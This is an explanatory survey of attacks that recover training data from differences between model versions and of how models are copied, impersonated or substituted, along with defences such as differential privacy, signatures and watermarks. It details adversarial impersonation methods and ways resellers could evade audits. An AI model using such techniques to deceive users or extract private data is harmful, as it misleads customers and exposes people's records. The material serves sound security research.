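An attacker can learn something about an update without seeing the model's weights. In *Updates-Leak*, Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) sent the same 100 inputs to a classifier before and after an update and subtracted one set of probabilities from the other. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 numbers. No simple formula can recover a record from these numbers, so the team trained a neural network to do it. To get training examples for this network, the attacker builds a similar classifier, uses known records to make 10,000 different updated versions of it, and measures how the probabilities change in each one.

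When the owner had added a single record, the attack identified its class 96% of the time for small colour photographs and 68% of the time for handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. Reconstructions of the added photographs had about half the error of picking a random photograph from the same class. For digits, which look much alike anyway, the error was only 22% lower.

Reconstructions from updates with 100 photographs were blurry, such as a smudged aeroplane on a blue background. They were about 20% better than those from a method that ignored the update and instead sorted the attacker's own photographs into 100 groups and took a typical one from each. Much of the apparent reconstruction therefore comes from general knowledge of what such photographs look like. The attack also depends on having suitable data. When an attack on a model of New York locations used data from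 Los Angeles, it still identified the class 89% of the time, down from 97%, but the reconstruction error rose by more than half.

In *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models* (2019), Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues compared the probabilities that two versions of a language model gave to each possible next token, which required no data of their own. Their differential score adds up how much the probability of each token in a phrase has risen, given the tokens before it. If an update raises the probabilities of a phrase's three tokens from 0.01, 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.02, 0.70 and 0.90, the score is 0.01 + 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.31, out of a possible 3. To find high-scoring phrases, the attacker starts with the tokens whose probability rose most, extends each one token by token, and keeps only the best candidates at every step.

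The Microsoft team first planted made-up five-token phrases, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices", in 20 million tokens of Reddit comments. A phrase made of rare words scored 2.83 out of 5 after appearing five times, and 3.91 after 50 times. In most tests, the planted phrase ranked first in the search. Phrases that began with common words were harder to find because the search tended to discard them early.

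The team then used real messages. They trained one model on the Reddit comments and another, from scratch, on the same comments plus messages from an ice hockey newsgroup, equal to about 1% of the original data. The highest-scoring phrases included "National Hockey League champions" and "Minnesota North Stars playoff". In a similar test with a newsgroup on Middle Eastern politics, a search that began with the word "Turkey" returned "Turkey searched an American plane" as its second result. That sentence, which appeared six times in the messages, was not among the top 10,000 results when the same search used only the new model. This is direct evidence that comparing the two models reveals more than the new model alone.

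An attacker would find it harder to recover exact text without knowing how it begins. The search missed the sentence about the plane when it started with no words. "Israel sealed off the occupied lands", which appeared twice, ranked near the top only after the attacker supplied five of its six words. Some high-scoring phrases, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", weren't in the messages. The attacker can therefore learn the subject of an update quite reliably but can't easily tell whether a particular phrase came from the messages. The method also requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which anyone can compute from published weights but commercial APIs generally don't return.

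### When a deletion exposes the deleted record

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people ask a company to erase their data. The most thorough way to remove a record from a machine-learning model is to retrain the model from scratch without it. This is one form of machine unlearning, and it produces the two versions an attacker wants to compare, one trained with the record and one without.

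*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an attacker could tell from both versions' answers that a particular record had been deleted. The attacker already has the record, queries both versions with it, and gives the two sets of probabilities to a classifier trained on practice models to recognize deletions. The table compares this attack with ordinary membership inference on the original model alone. Each score is the chance that the attack ranks a randomly chosen deleted record above a record that was never in the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

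| Model and data | Original version only | Both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Instagram check-ins | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| Decision tree, census records | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Large image classifier, photographs | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small image classifier, handwritten digits | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| Small neural network, census records | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the attack can succeed on models that perform almost as well on new data as on their training data, which normally resist membership inference. The decision tree is one example. The models in the last two rows also perform about equally well on new and training data, but they leaked almost nothing. Similar performance on the two is therefore a poor guide to whether a deletion is safe.

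Revealing that someone's record was deleted can itself harm them, for instance if everyone in the training data had a certain disease. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024) also recovered the contents of deleted records by comparing the weights of simple models before and after retraining.

Full retraining complicates the arithmetic, because the weight change is no longer proportional to the deleted record's inputs. Suppose a linear model with two inputs has three training records: (3, 0) and (0, 1), both with the answer 0, and (1, 2) with the answer 4.6. The best weights are (0.1, 1.8). After the owner deletes the third record and retrains, the weights are (0, 0). They changed in the ratio 1 to 18, although the deleted record's inputs are in the ratio 1 to 2. The first weight hardly moved because the record (3, 0) had kept it close to zero.

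To correct for the influence of the other records, the attacker multiplies the change by a matrix C, which adds up the products of every pair of inputs over all the records. Here its rows are (10, 2) and (2, 5), and the multiplication gives (4.6, 9.2), which is in the ratio 1 to 2. In general,

C(w_before − w_after) = αx

where α is the retrained model's error on the deleted record. The attacker can't calculate C without the private data, but can estimate it from public data of the same kind. As before, the constant term then fixes the scale.

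Bertran and colleagues tested this on models that predict income from American census data, and their reconstructions of the deleted records were almost perfect. Ordinary membership inference on linear models for the same kind of data did little better than guessing. Deleting a record therefore exposed it, even though the original model posed little privacy risk by itself. A better deletion method would not have helped, since the owner in these experiments retrained the model from scratch.

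Similar methods recovered recognisable pictures from image classifiers that computed 4,096 fixed features from each picture and trained only a final layer. These classifiers were weak, with at most about 50% accuracy on colour photographs. The attack requires approximations when the model isn't a linear regression. In some tests, it did no better than choosing the public record whose prediction had changed most.

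An attacker who doesn't have the weights of a model this simple could solve for them from precise answers, as in the 2016 attacks on cloud services. Doing this once before the deletion and once after would give the weights of both versions. In a large dataset, though, one record changes the weights so little that rounding could hide the effect.

*Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, argues that getting access to both versions is sometimes impractical, especially for someone who can only send queries. This is a fair objection to Chen's attack, because the attacker must have asked about the right record before its deletion. The objection is weaker against Salem's attack, which uses the same 100 inputs whatever the update contains, so anyone could send them regularly and store the answers. Old versions can also remain available because owners can't recall downloaded models and some users are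 slow to install new ones.

Granting one person's deletion request may also weaken the privacy of people whose records remain in the training data. Chen's team found only a small effect, with scores below 0.6, but *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025), which focuses on image classifiers, reports that access to both versions of the model makes the remaining records significantly easier to identify.

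### What fine-tuning leaves behind

The weights of a fine-tuned language model and those of the model it came from are often both public. DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and of its base model, and Meta did the same for Llama 3. The leaked model Miqu also has a public predecessor, Llama 2. Fine-tuning also uses much less data than the original training, often under a gigabyte of text, so the weights have more room to record it.

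Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the difference between the two sets of weights to look for the data behind it. Unlike pixels, tokens don't allow gradual adjustment, so the team selected passages from existing public text:

1. The fine-tuned model labels a large collection of passages, for example by news topic.
2. For each passage, the attacker calculates how one training step on it would change the base model's last layer. They repeat this at points between the base model and the fine-tuned one, to imitate the intermediate stages they can't see.
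3. The attacker builds up a set of passages whose combined changes point in the same direction as the actual change in the weights.

The third step matters because the passages that individually match best tend to be nearly identical to each other. On the news task, a set made up of the best individual matches trained a worse model than a random set did.

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's published GPT-2 models on 10,000 examples and tested the full method on them. They selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000, none of which came from the fine-tuning data, and trained new models on the selected passages. The table shows the new models' accuracy.

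| Task | Random passages | Selected passages | Original fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

In a separate test with Llama models, Morris and colleagues found that the selected passages trained much better models than random ones but were hardly any more similar to the original data. Such a substitute may be valuable to a competitor who wants to train a comparable model, but it is much less of a threat to a person whose messages were in the original data, unless those messages are also in the public collection. The method improved when the team added real fine-tuning data to the collection, so it may help an attacker identify the true source from a list of candidates.

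Another way to compare the two models is to run them on the same text and look at their internal values. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this with 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. The team recorded the values in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text, subtracted the base model's values from the fine-tuned model's, and averaged the differences over all the texts. The resulting list of numbers for each of the five positions represents what fine-tuning added to the model's processing of any text.

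To interpret these numbers, the team translated them into the closest matching tokens and also added an amplified version of them to the fine-tuned model's internal values while it was writing. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "culinary", and when the model was asked for a joke with the amplified numbers added, it wrote something like a baking manual. The team tried the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that had these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

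One of the 33 models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, in the subliminal learning experiment by Cloud and colleagues. The comparison revealed "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", though none of these words was in the training data. It therefore detects the effect of fine-tuning, which isn't always the same as the content of the training data.

| Attack | Access to both versions | What it recovers |
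|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | Probabilities for 100 fixed inputs | Classes of new records and rough reconstructions |
| Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues | Probabilities for all possible next tokens | The subject of an update and some exact phrases |
| Chen and colleagues | Probabilities for one known record | Whether the owner deleted that record |
| *Dual-View Inference Attack* | Answers to queries | Whether a remaining record was in the training data |
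| Bertran and colleagues | Weights | The contents of a deleted record |
| Morris and colleagues | Weights | Public text that can replace the fine-tuning data |
| *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* | Internal values, which require the weights | The subject and purpose of the fine-tuning |

### What blurs the difference

Individual records are harder to recover from larger updates. If the linear model from the first example takes a combined step on two records, the weight change is a sum such as 0.2 × (1, −2, 3) + 0.1 × (4, 0, −1) = (0.6, −0.4, 0.5). This isn't proportional to either record, and countless other pairs would give the same total. Attacks that use the models' answers also become less accurate. Chen's score for logistic regression fell from about 0.97 for one deletion to 0.84 when the owner deleted ten of the 5,000 records together. It was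 0.94 when the owner deleted ten records and added ten new ones, although that ought to be harder.

Training on the same records many times also makes the weight change harder to interpret, since each step starts from different weights and a different error. But repetition doesn't necessarily protect the records, because it strengthens their effect on the model's answers. In Salem's experiments, the attacker's estimate of how many records belonged to each class improved by about 25% when the owner trained on the new data ten times instead of twice.

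Mixing in other data reduced one kind of leak but not another. Zanella-Béguelin's team combined a planted phrase with as much new public text as there was in the original dataset, then retrained the model from scratch. The phrase's score stayed at 3.04. In the study of narrow fine-tuning, however, mixing in ordinary web text removed most of the traces. Ordinary text may train a model not to bring up a fine-tuning topic, such as cakes, in unrelated contexts without making it forget a specific sentence it has learned.

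Training on other data afterwards worked better for the planted phrase. Its score was 3.27 when the private and public text came in the same stage of continued training, and 0.26 when the owner added another stage with new public text before releasing the model. The test used only one made-up phrase, so a similar reduction isn't guaranteed for other data.

Knowing the starting point matters most for methods that subtract one model's weights from the other's. If an owner retrains a neural network from new random values, nearly all the weights change for reasons unrelated to the data, and a unit may end up computing something different. A linear regression avoids this problem because it normally has a single best solution, wherever training starts. Comparing the two models' answers also avoids it, as the hockey experiment shows. Fine-tuned weights usually stay so close to the originals that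 an attacker could identify a public base model by comparing files, even if whoever fine-tuned it tried to hide which one they used.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only defence discussed here that sets a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn. It requires some randomness in training and compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. For any set O of possible trained models, a training procedure F must satisfy

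Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[F(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing the record hardly changes the probability of any outcome. The term δ, often about one in 100,000, allows for rare exceptions.

Suppose an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that your record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can raise that estimate to at most 52.5% if ε is 0.1, 73% if it is 1, and 99.3% if it is 5. The limit holds whatever method the attacker uses and whatever else they know, even if they compare the model with an earlier version trained without your record.

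The usual way to train such a model is to limit each record's contribution at every step and add random noise proportional to that limit. If the owner of the linear model adds noise of (−0.5, 0.7, 0.1) to the change of (0.2, −0.4, 0.6), the published weights move by (−0.3, 0.3, 0.7), which no longer points to the record.

Each new version trained on a record weakens that record's privacy guarantee. By the simplest calculation, the values of ε add up, so a record used in twelve monthly retrainings with an ε of 1 each has a total of 12, which is almost no guarantee. More careful calculations give a total that grows more slowly, roughly with the square root of the number of versions when each ε is small. If the owner deletes a record and retrains from scratch, later versions add nothing to that record's total.

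Differential privacy also protects groups less well than single records. If the guarantee for one record is ε, the guarantee for a group of k records is kε, and a larger ε means weaker protection. Someone who contributed 50 messages therefore has much less protection than someone who contributed one. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that to protect all the new data in an update as a group, the new model would have to behave almost exactly like the old one, and there would be little point in releasing it. If an update is supposed to teach the model about hockey, differential privacy can hide what one fan wrote but can't hide that the update was about hockey.

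Differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy. The same team trained small language models on about 900,000 tokens of text. Without differential privacy, the model predicted the next token correctly about 23% of the time. Accuracy fell to 13.3% with an ε of 111 and to 11.9% with an ε of 5. The planted phrase's score fell from 3.94 to nearly zero in both cases, but the models were so poor that they mostly predicted common words such as "is". The drop in accuracy would probably be smaller with more data, because the noise matters less when each step averages over more records.

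An ε of 111 stopped this attack, though it provides almost no formal guarantee, since e¹¹¹ is about 10⁴⁸. The formula gives the worst case, and real attacks often achieve much less. An owner who chooses a large ε to preserve accuracy may still stop known attacks, but has almost no guarantee against better ones.

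## Passing one model off as another

Impersonation covers four deceptions, of which only the first two involve a copy of a model. A developer can publish a copy of someone else's model as its own work. An attacker can use a copy to design a photograph or recording that the original model misidentifies as another person. A company can secretly use a rival's model to answer its customers, and a reseller can charge for an expensive model while running a cheap one.

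### A Tsinghua model released from Stanford

At the end of May 2024, a small team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a language model that could also interpret images. The South China Morning Post reported that its performance attracted worldwide attention. Within days, other developers noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest.

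Yicai Global reported that the two models had the same structure and configuration file. The explanation could have been fairly innocent, since both teams started from Meta's Llama 3 and anyone could reuse MiniCPM's published code. According to Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*, Llama3-V could also read the ancient Chinese script on bamboo slips owned by Tsinghua, and it made the same mistakes as MiniCPM. This was harder to explain. Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said that his group had scanned and annotated the slips by hand and never published the data.

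Strong models often choose the same wrong answers, so shared mistakes are usually weak evidence of copying. In this case they were strong evidence, because an independent team without the data had no obvious way to acquire the ability. They still didn't show whether Llama3-V contained MiniCPM's weights or had been trained on its answers.

Comparing the weights can settle that. BestHub's *Plagiarism Allegations Between Stanford's Llama3‑V and China's MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5 Model* reports that the differences between the two models' weights looked like random noise centred on zero. Further training would normally leave a more structured difference, and parts that two teams had trained separately would have unrelated weights. One would expect such noise if somebody had added a small random number to each of the finished weights. BestHub is a weak source for such an important detail, but the students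 offered little defence. They admitted that their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's, and on 3 June they apologised for failing to credit its developers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). MiniCPM's weights were free to download, so nobody had to steal them, and the deception was about who had made the model.

### Using a copy to be mistaken for someone else

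A face-recognition system compares a new picture with a stored one and accepts it if their similarity score is high enough. To be accepted as someone else, an attacker can use a copy of the system to prepare an adversarial example that raises this score.

The copy doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. Suppose the original multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results to get a score, and accepts any picture that scores above zero. The attacker's picture scores −5, and their copy has the right sign for only 80% of the weights. The attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the copy's score. On the original, 8,000 of these shifts raise the score by 0.001 each and 2,000 lower it by 0.001 each, so the score rises by 6, to 1, and the original accepts the picture. Random shifts of the same size would typically change the score by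 only about 0.1.

Papernot and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker can build a good enough copy from labels alone, without knowing the target's architecture or having its training data. They labelled a small set of inputs by querying the target and trained a copy on them. They then moved each input in the direction that changed the copy's answer fastest, queried the target on the new inputs and retrained the copy. This concentrated the queries near the boundaries between classes. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84% of the images they altered using the copy, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89%.

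Those figures count any wrong answer, but an impersonator needs a particular one. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested both on a commercial image-labelling service. They altered pictures to make public image classifiers give a chosen wrong label, then sent the pictures to the service. Of the pictures designed to fool one classifier, 57% got an irrelevant label from the service, but only 2% got a label close to the chosen one. Designing each picture to fool several classifiers at once raised the 2% to 18%. A copy trained on the service's answers might have done better, since these classifiers were not trained on them.

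Impersonation can work very well when the attacker has the model's exact parameters. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif and colleagues designed patterned glasses frames for a face-recognition model they had full access to, then printed and wore them. The model identified one male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the test images. Attackers may not need a copy if the system returns a score. They can query it repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the score. *Who is Real Bob?* (2021) reports a 99% success rate in using this method to get speaker-recognition systems to accept a recording as another person's voice. A copy is more useful against a system that reports only acceptance or rejection, or locks the user out after a few failures.

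### Claude's answers under other companies' names

In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot AI of secretly forwarding some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as those of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic said Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Opus, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, so a typical account would not have stood out by its volume.

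DeepSeek allegedly did the same to customers who reached its models through coding programs such as Claude Code and OpenCode. It checked incoming requests for text that identified these programs and relayed a selection to Opus. Anthropic gives no separate count for these requests. Xiaomi, by contrast, replayed its customers' conversations to Claude for training data but doesn't seem to have shown the customers Claude's answers.

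Relaying is a misuse of access to the real Claude and doesn't involve a stolen copy. The customers were deceived, though they may well have received better answers than they had paid for. In Anthropic's account, the companies gained material for training their own models, and the customers lost control of their data. One user, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of a single person from cameras in Chengdu. An engineer working for a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed internal code and working credentials from several large companies. Relayed DeepSeek requests included live credentials for a Russian government database. Anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek's models through the affected services may also have measured Claude's ability without knowing it.

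All of this is Anthropic's account. Moonshot declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond to a request, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's internet regulator investigated both companies over the claim, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks* (2026) relays reports that officials interviewed senior staff at the companies' offices and that Beijing feared military, police and corporate secrets had reached the United States. The investigation doesn't confirm the accusation, but it is notable that a Chinese regulator pursued this claim when the Commerce Ministry had just dismissed the wider distillation claims as baseless.

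### Cheap models sold as expensive ones

Resellers have the opposite incentive, since they profit by replacing an expensive model with a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini where the official providers don't. It found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Customers couldn't verify the identity of the individuals who ran 15 of the 17.

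The team bought access from three of the more popular resellers and tested 24 endpoints, each offering a named model. They used LLMmap, a method that sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the test, and three more (12.5%) differed substantially from the official model. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API but about 37% through each reseller. Measured rates of harmful answers also shifted, some up and some down, so a safety study that relied on a reseller could have drawn conclusions about the wrong model.

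The audit is good evidence that the endpoints didn't behave as advertised, but weaker evidence about which models they were running. A low exam score might come from a faulty service. Zhang and colleagues treat an endpoint as a likely substitution only when its answers match a particular other model, and they note that even a match is probabilistic and doesn't show intent. They also don't extend their rates to the 14 services they didn't test. A pass doesn't guarantee much either, because a reseller can switch models the day after the audit.

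### Telling models apart by their text

Asking a language model what it is isn't a reliable check, because the model can't inspect its own file. Its answer comes only from its training data or from instructions that precede the user's question, and either can be misleading. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity 500 times each. At best, the answers named the model's family or developer. Fewer than 5% of the answers about technical details, such as the number of parameters, were right. A hidden instruction telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA made them much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

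If a service's model calls itself Claude, it may be Claude, or it may have picked up the name from training data or a prompt. That answer alone isn't enough to tell whether the service is relaying queries to Claude or running a model distilled from it.

Another approach is to train a classifier to recognise each model's writing style. Earlier research found that such classifiers were right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% of the time for larger and smaller models from the same family. Cai and colleagues tried this on a subtler substitution, in which the provider runs the right model but stores its weights in 8 bits instead of 16 to save memory. They trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version and tested them on 1,000 more. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, while random guessing would give 50%.

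#### Comparing two APIs

An auditor can also send the same prompts to the suspect service and to a trusted one, and test whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model. Cai and colleagues used a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. In this version, it counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position:

MMD² = (average matches between two trusted answers) + (average matches between two suspect answers) − 2 × (average matches between a trusted and a suspect answer)

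Suppose the trusted model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the suspect model outputs each half the time. Two trusted answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two suspect answers match with probability 0.5, and a trusted and a suspect answer match with probability 0.5. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18, whereas it would be zero for identical models.

With a limited number of answers, the measured MMD² is rarely exactly zero, even for an honest service. To allow for chance, the auditor pools the two sets of answers, splits them again at random and recalculates MMD², repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as high as the original, the auditor rejects the service's claim. This threshold means the test also rejects about 5% of honest services.

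A reseller can make detection much harder by substituting only some answers. If the suspect model handles a fifth of the requests in the example, "yes" falls from 80% to 74%, and MMD² falls from 0.18 to 0.0072, one twenty-fifth as much. Cai and colleagues ran the test on 8-bit versions of smaller models, using 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens. Even when every answer came from the altered version, the test detected it less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is no better than the test's false alarm rate.

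Honest services also differ from one another, since a provider may use a different temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens), discourage repetition or add its own instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to tell these differences from substitution by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. An honest change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that are unusual at any temperature. The test is therefore based on the most surprising answers rather than the average.

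Its data are 143,955 responses from 26 honest endpoints serving two open models and seven endpoints serving six substitutes. The paper reports that competing methods, once adjusted to tolerate the same honest settings, had no power to detect a service that used a substitute for 10% of 200 answers. The approach suits open models better than closed ones because calculating how surprising an answer is requires the advertised model's probabilities. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test that also tries to name the substitute and estimate its share of the traffic.

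| Test | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Cai and colleagues) | 10,000 training and 1,000 test answers per model version | 48.7–51.7% accuracy on 8-bit versions |
| MMD (Cai and colleagues) | 25 prompts, 100 simulated audits per comparison | Under 20% detection of 8-bit versions of smaller models |
| LLMmap (Zhang and colleagues) | 24 endpoints at three resellers | 11 failed, 3 more differed substantially |
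| Competing methods (*API-TAIL*) | 200 requests, 10% substituted | No detection power |

The LLMmap result is a count of suspicious endpoints, so it can't be compared with the other rows, where the researchers knew the truth.

Any of these tests can fail if the provider recognises the auditor. A reseller could send well-known exam questions to the real model and everything else to the cheap one, so audit prompts should look like ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues suggest a firmer solution, trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a chip that can prove to the customer which program and weights they are running. But the provider has to install them, and a cheating reseller has no reason to.

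### A signature in the shape of the outputs

Probabilities give much better evidence of a model's identity than text does. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* identifies a model by the many-dimensional ellipsoid on which all its outputs lie.

In the four-token model used earlier to explain the attack on OpenAI's last layer, the last layer has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1), so all the model's outputs lie on a plane. Suppose normalisation gives every hidden vector a length of 1. The hidden vector (0.6, 0.8) produces the logits (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, 0.4). Someone who knows the last layer can check this output by recovering (0.6, 0.8) from the logits and confirming that 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The logits (0.6, 0.6, 1.2, 0.6) are also on the plane, but this model could not have produced them, because the hidden vector recovered from them is (0.6, 0.6), whose squares add up to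 0.72.

The researchers tested the method on four open models, including Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss. They first shifted each model's outputs onto the others' planes, so that the plane alone couldn't identify the source. Each model's outputs were still closer to its own ellipse than to any other model's, by several orders of magnitude. The method even distinguished two neighbouring saved versions of the same model. It needed only one output, provided that output included the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

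One proposal is to use the ellipse as a secret key. A provider would share it with a trusted third party, who could then settle a dispute over whether the provider's model had produced a harmful answer. However, someone could save genuine outputs and rearrange them into a text the model never produced, and each step would still be authentic. A more basic obstacle is that the check needs at least as many log-probabilities as the model's width, and few commercial APIs still return them.

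### Whether stolen parameters allow forgery

The 2024 attack on OpenAI's last layer recovers the plane, so an attacker can fabricate new outputs that lie on it. The attack doesn't recover the ellipse, because the transformation G remains unknown.

An attacker finds the ellipse by fitting it to the model's outputs. For a model with a width of two, an ellipse centred on zero has the equation ax² + bxy + cy² = 1, with three unknowns, so three outputs are enough. The number of unknowns, and so of outputs needed, grows with the square of the width and reaches about 8.4 million at a width of 4,096. The table gives the paper's estimates at OpenAI's prices in September 2025.

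| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Up to 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B, at gpt-4-turbo's price | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

Calculating the ellipse is even harder. The time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width makes the calculation take 64 times as long. The researchers recovered the ellipse of a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. They guessed by extrapolation that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They couldn't rule out a faster method that nobody has found.

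None of this protects a model whose weight file has leaked. Anyone with the complete last layer and its normalisation settings can choose any hidden vector of the right length, multiply it by the layer's matrix and get an output that has a valid signature but that the model never produced. The third party who holds the key can also forge signatures this way, because forging them requires the same numbers as checking them.

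#### Rankings instead of probabilities

*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signature that requires only the order of the tokens, from most to least likely. In the four-token model, the first logit is always the average of the second and the fourth, so the first token always ranks between those two. Only 8 of the 24 orders can therefore occur. In a real model, the orders that can occur are such a tiny fraction of the total that two models are extremely unlikely to share a full ranking.

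To forge this signature, an attacker must construct a last layer that can produce the same set of rankings. Finlayson and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard, even for an attacker who has seen every ranking the model can produce. Because the proof concerns the worst case, they also tried forging the signature of a random matrix with 128 rows and 64 columns. They generally failed to fit a new matrix to more than 50 rankings. At 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original.

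The paper also shows that full rankings approximately reveal the last layer, which contradicts the common assumption that this kind of theft requires probabilities. The approximation is too rough to forge the signature. An API could prevent even this leak by returning only the top part of each ranking, but that part has to be long enough to identify the model. A test on one ranking needed the top 2,481 tokens to tell Olmo 3 8B from its instruction-trained version, whereas OpenAI's API returned 20 in 2024.

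The proof of unforgeability covers only copying the whole set of rankings. It is not known whether an attacker could forge a single ranking without the real parameters. An attacker who has the real last layer can produce any number of valid rankings.

That limitation is useful for checking a claimed leak of a secret model. If the suspect file can produce rankings collected from the official API, the leaker almost certainly had the real weights. Failing the test doesn't prove the file is fake, however. One extra training step, which changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, was enough to make all 100 test rankings impossible for the altered model, and storing the weights with fewer bits also changed the signature completely. The leaked Miqu file was a quantised version of Mistral's model, so it would presumably have failed this test despite being genuine. So would a copy disguised with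 a little random noise, as Llama3-V reportedly was.

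## Watermarks and fingerprints that identify a copy

A thief can change a model's weights by compressing or retraining it, so an owner who wants to recognise a stolen model needs a trait that survives such changes. The trait can be a watermark, which the owner adds, or a fingerprint, which the model already has. Which kind is useful depends on what the owner wants to prove: that someone is running a copy of their file, that someone trained a model on their model's answers, or that a particular text came from their model. Proof of one is seldom proof of another, because a developer can train on GPT's answers without ever having GPT's file, and a student can hand in an essay by Claude without training a model.

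### Secret trigger inputs

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers to mislabel 100 abstract pictures so that owners could prove a model file was theirs. They gave each picture a random label, such as "automobile", and added two of the pictures to every training batch. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 pictures and counts how many of the secret labels it returns. If an unrelated model with ten classes is equally likely to give any label, it should match about ten of them, and the chance that it would match 30 or more is about one in 40 million.

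The marked ten-class models matched all 100 labels, compared with 7% for an unmarked one. The mark barely changed accuracy. A model marked from the start of training classified 93.81% of test pictures correctly, compared with 93.42% for an unmarked one. With 100 classes, the marked model scored 73.67% and the unmarked one 74.01%.

The team then fine-tuned the marked models as a thief might, using as much data as in the original training. Marks taught from the start generally survived this better than marks added to a finished model. In the 100-class model whose mark was added after training, replacing the output layer and retraining all the other layers removed much of the mark.

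Revealing the secret pictures to prove ownership can also make them useless as evidence later, because anyone who learns them can train a model to answer them differently. Adi and colleagues suggest preparing several sets and revealing one per dispute, or using a cryptographic protocol that lets the owner prove that the model gives the expected answers to the pictures without showing them.

### Why the mark is often missing from a distilled copy

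Trigger inputs work less well against someone who trains a copy on the target's answers. The thief sends ordinary inputs, which don't cause the target to produce the secret labels, so the copy never learns them. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small example.

Suppose a model takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if their sum is above 1. As a secret mark, the owner also makes it answer "yes" whenever x₂ is −1, which never happens in ordinary use. One network that does both computes

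ReLU(x₁) + 2·ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ + 2) + 1

and answers "yes" if the result is positive. For ordinary inputs, this simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1. When x₂ is −1, it simplifies to x₁, so the answer is "yes".

A copy trained on ordinary inputs might compute 0.96·ReLU(x₁) + 1.08·ReLU(x₂) − 1. It gives nearly the same answers as the original in ordinary use, but when x₂ is −1 the result is at most −0.04, so the copy answers "no" and the mark is lost, even though the thief did nothing to remove it.

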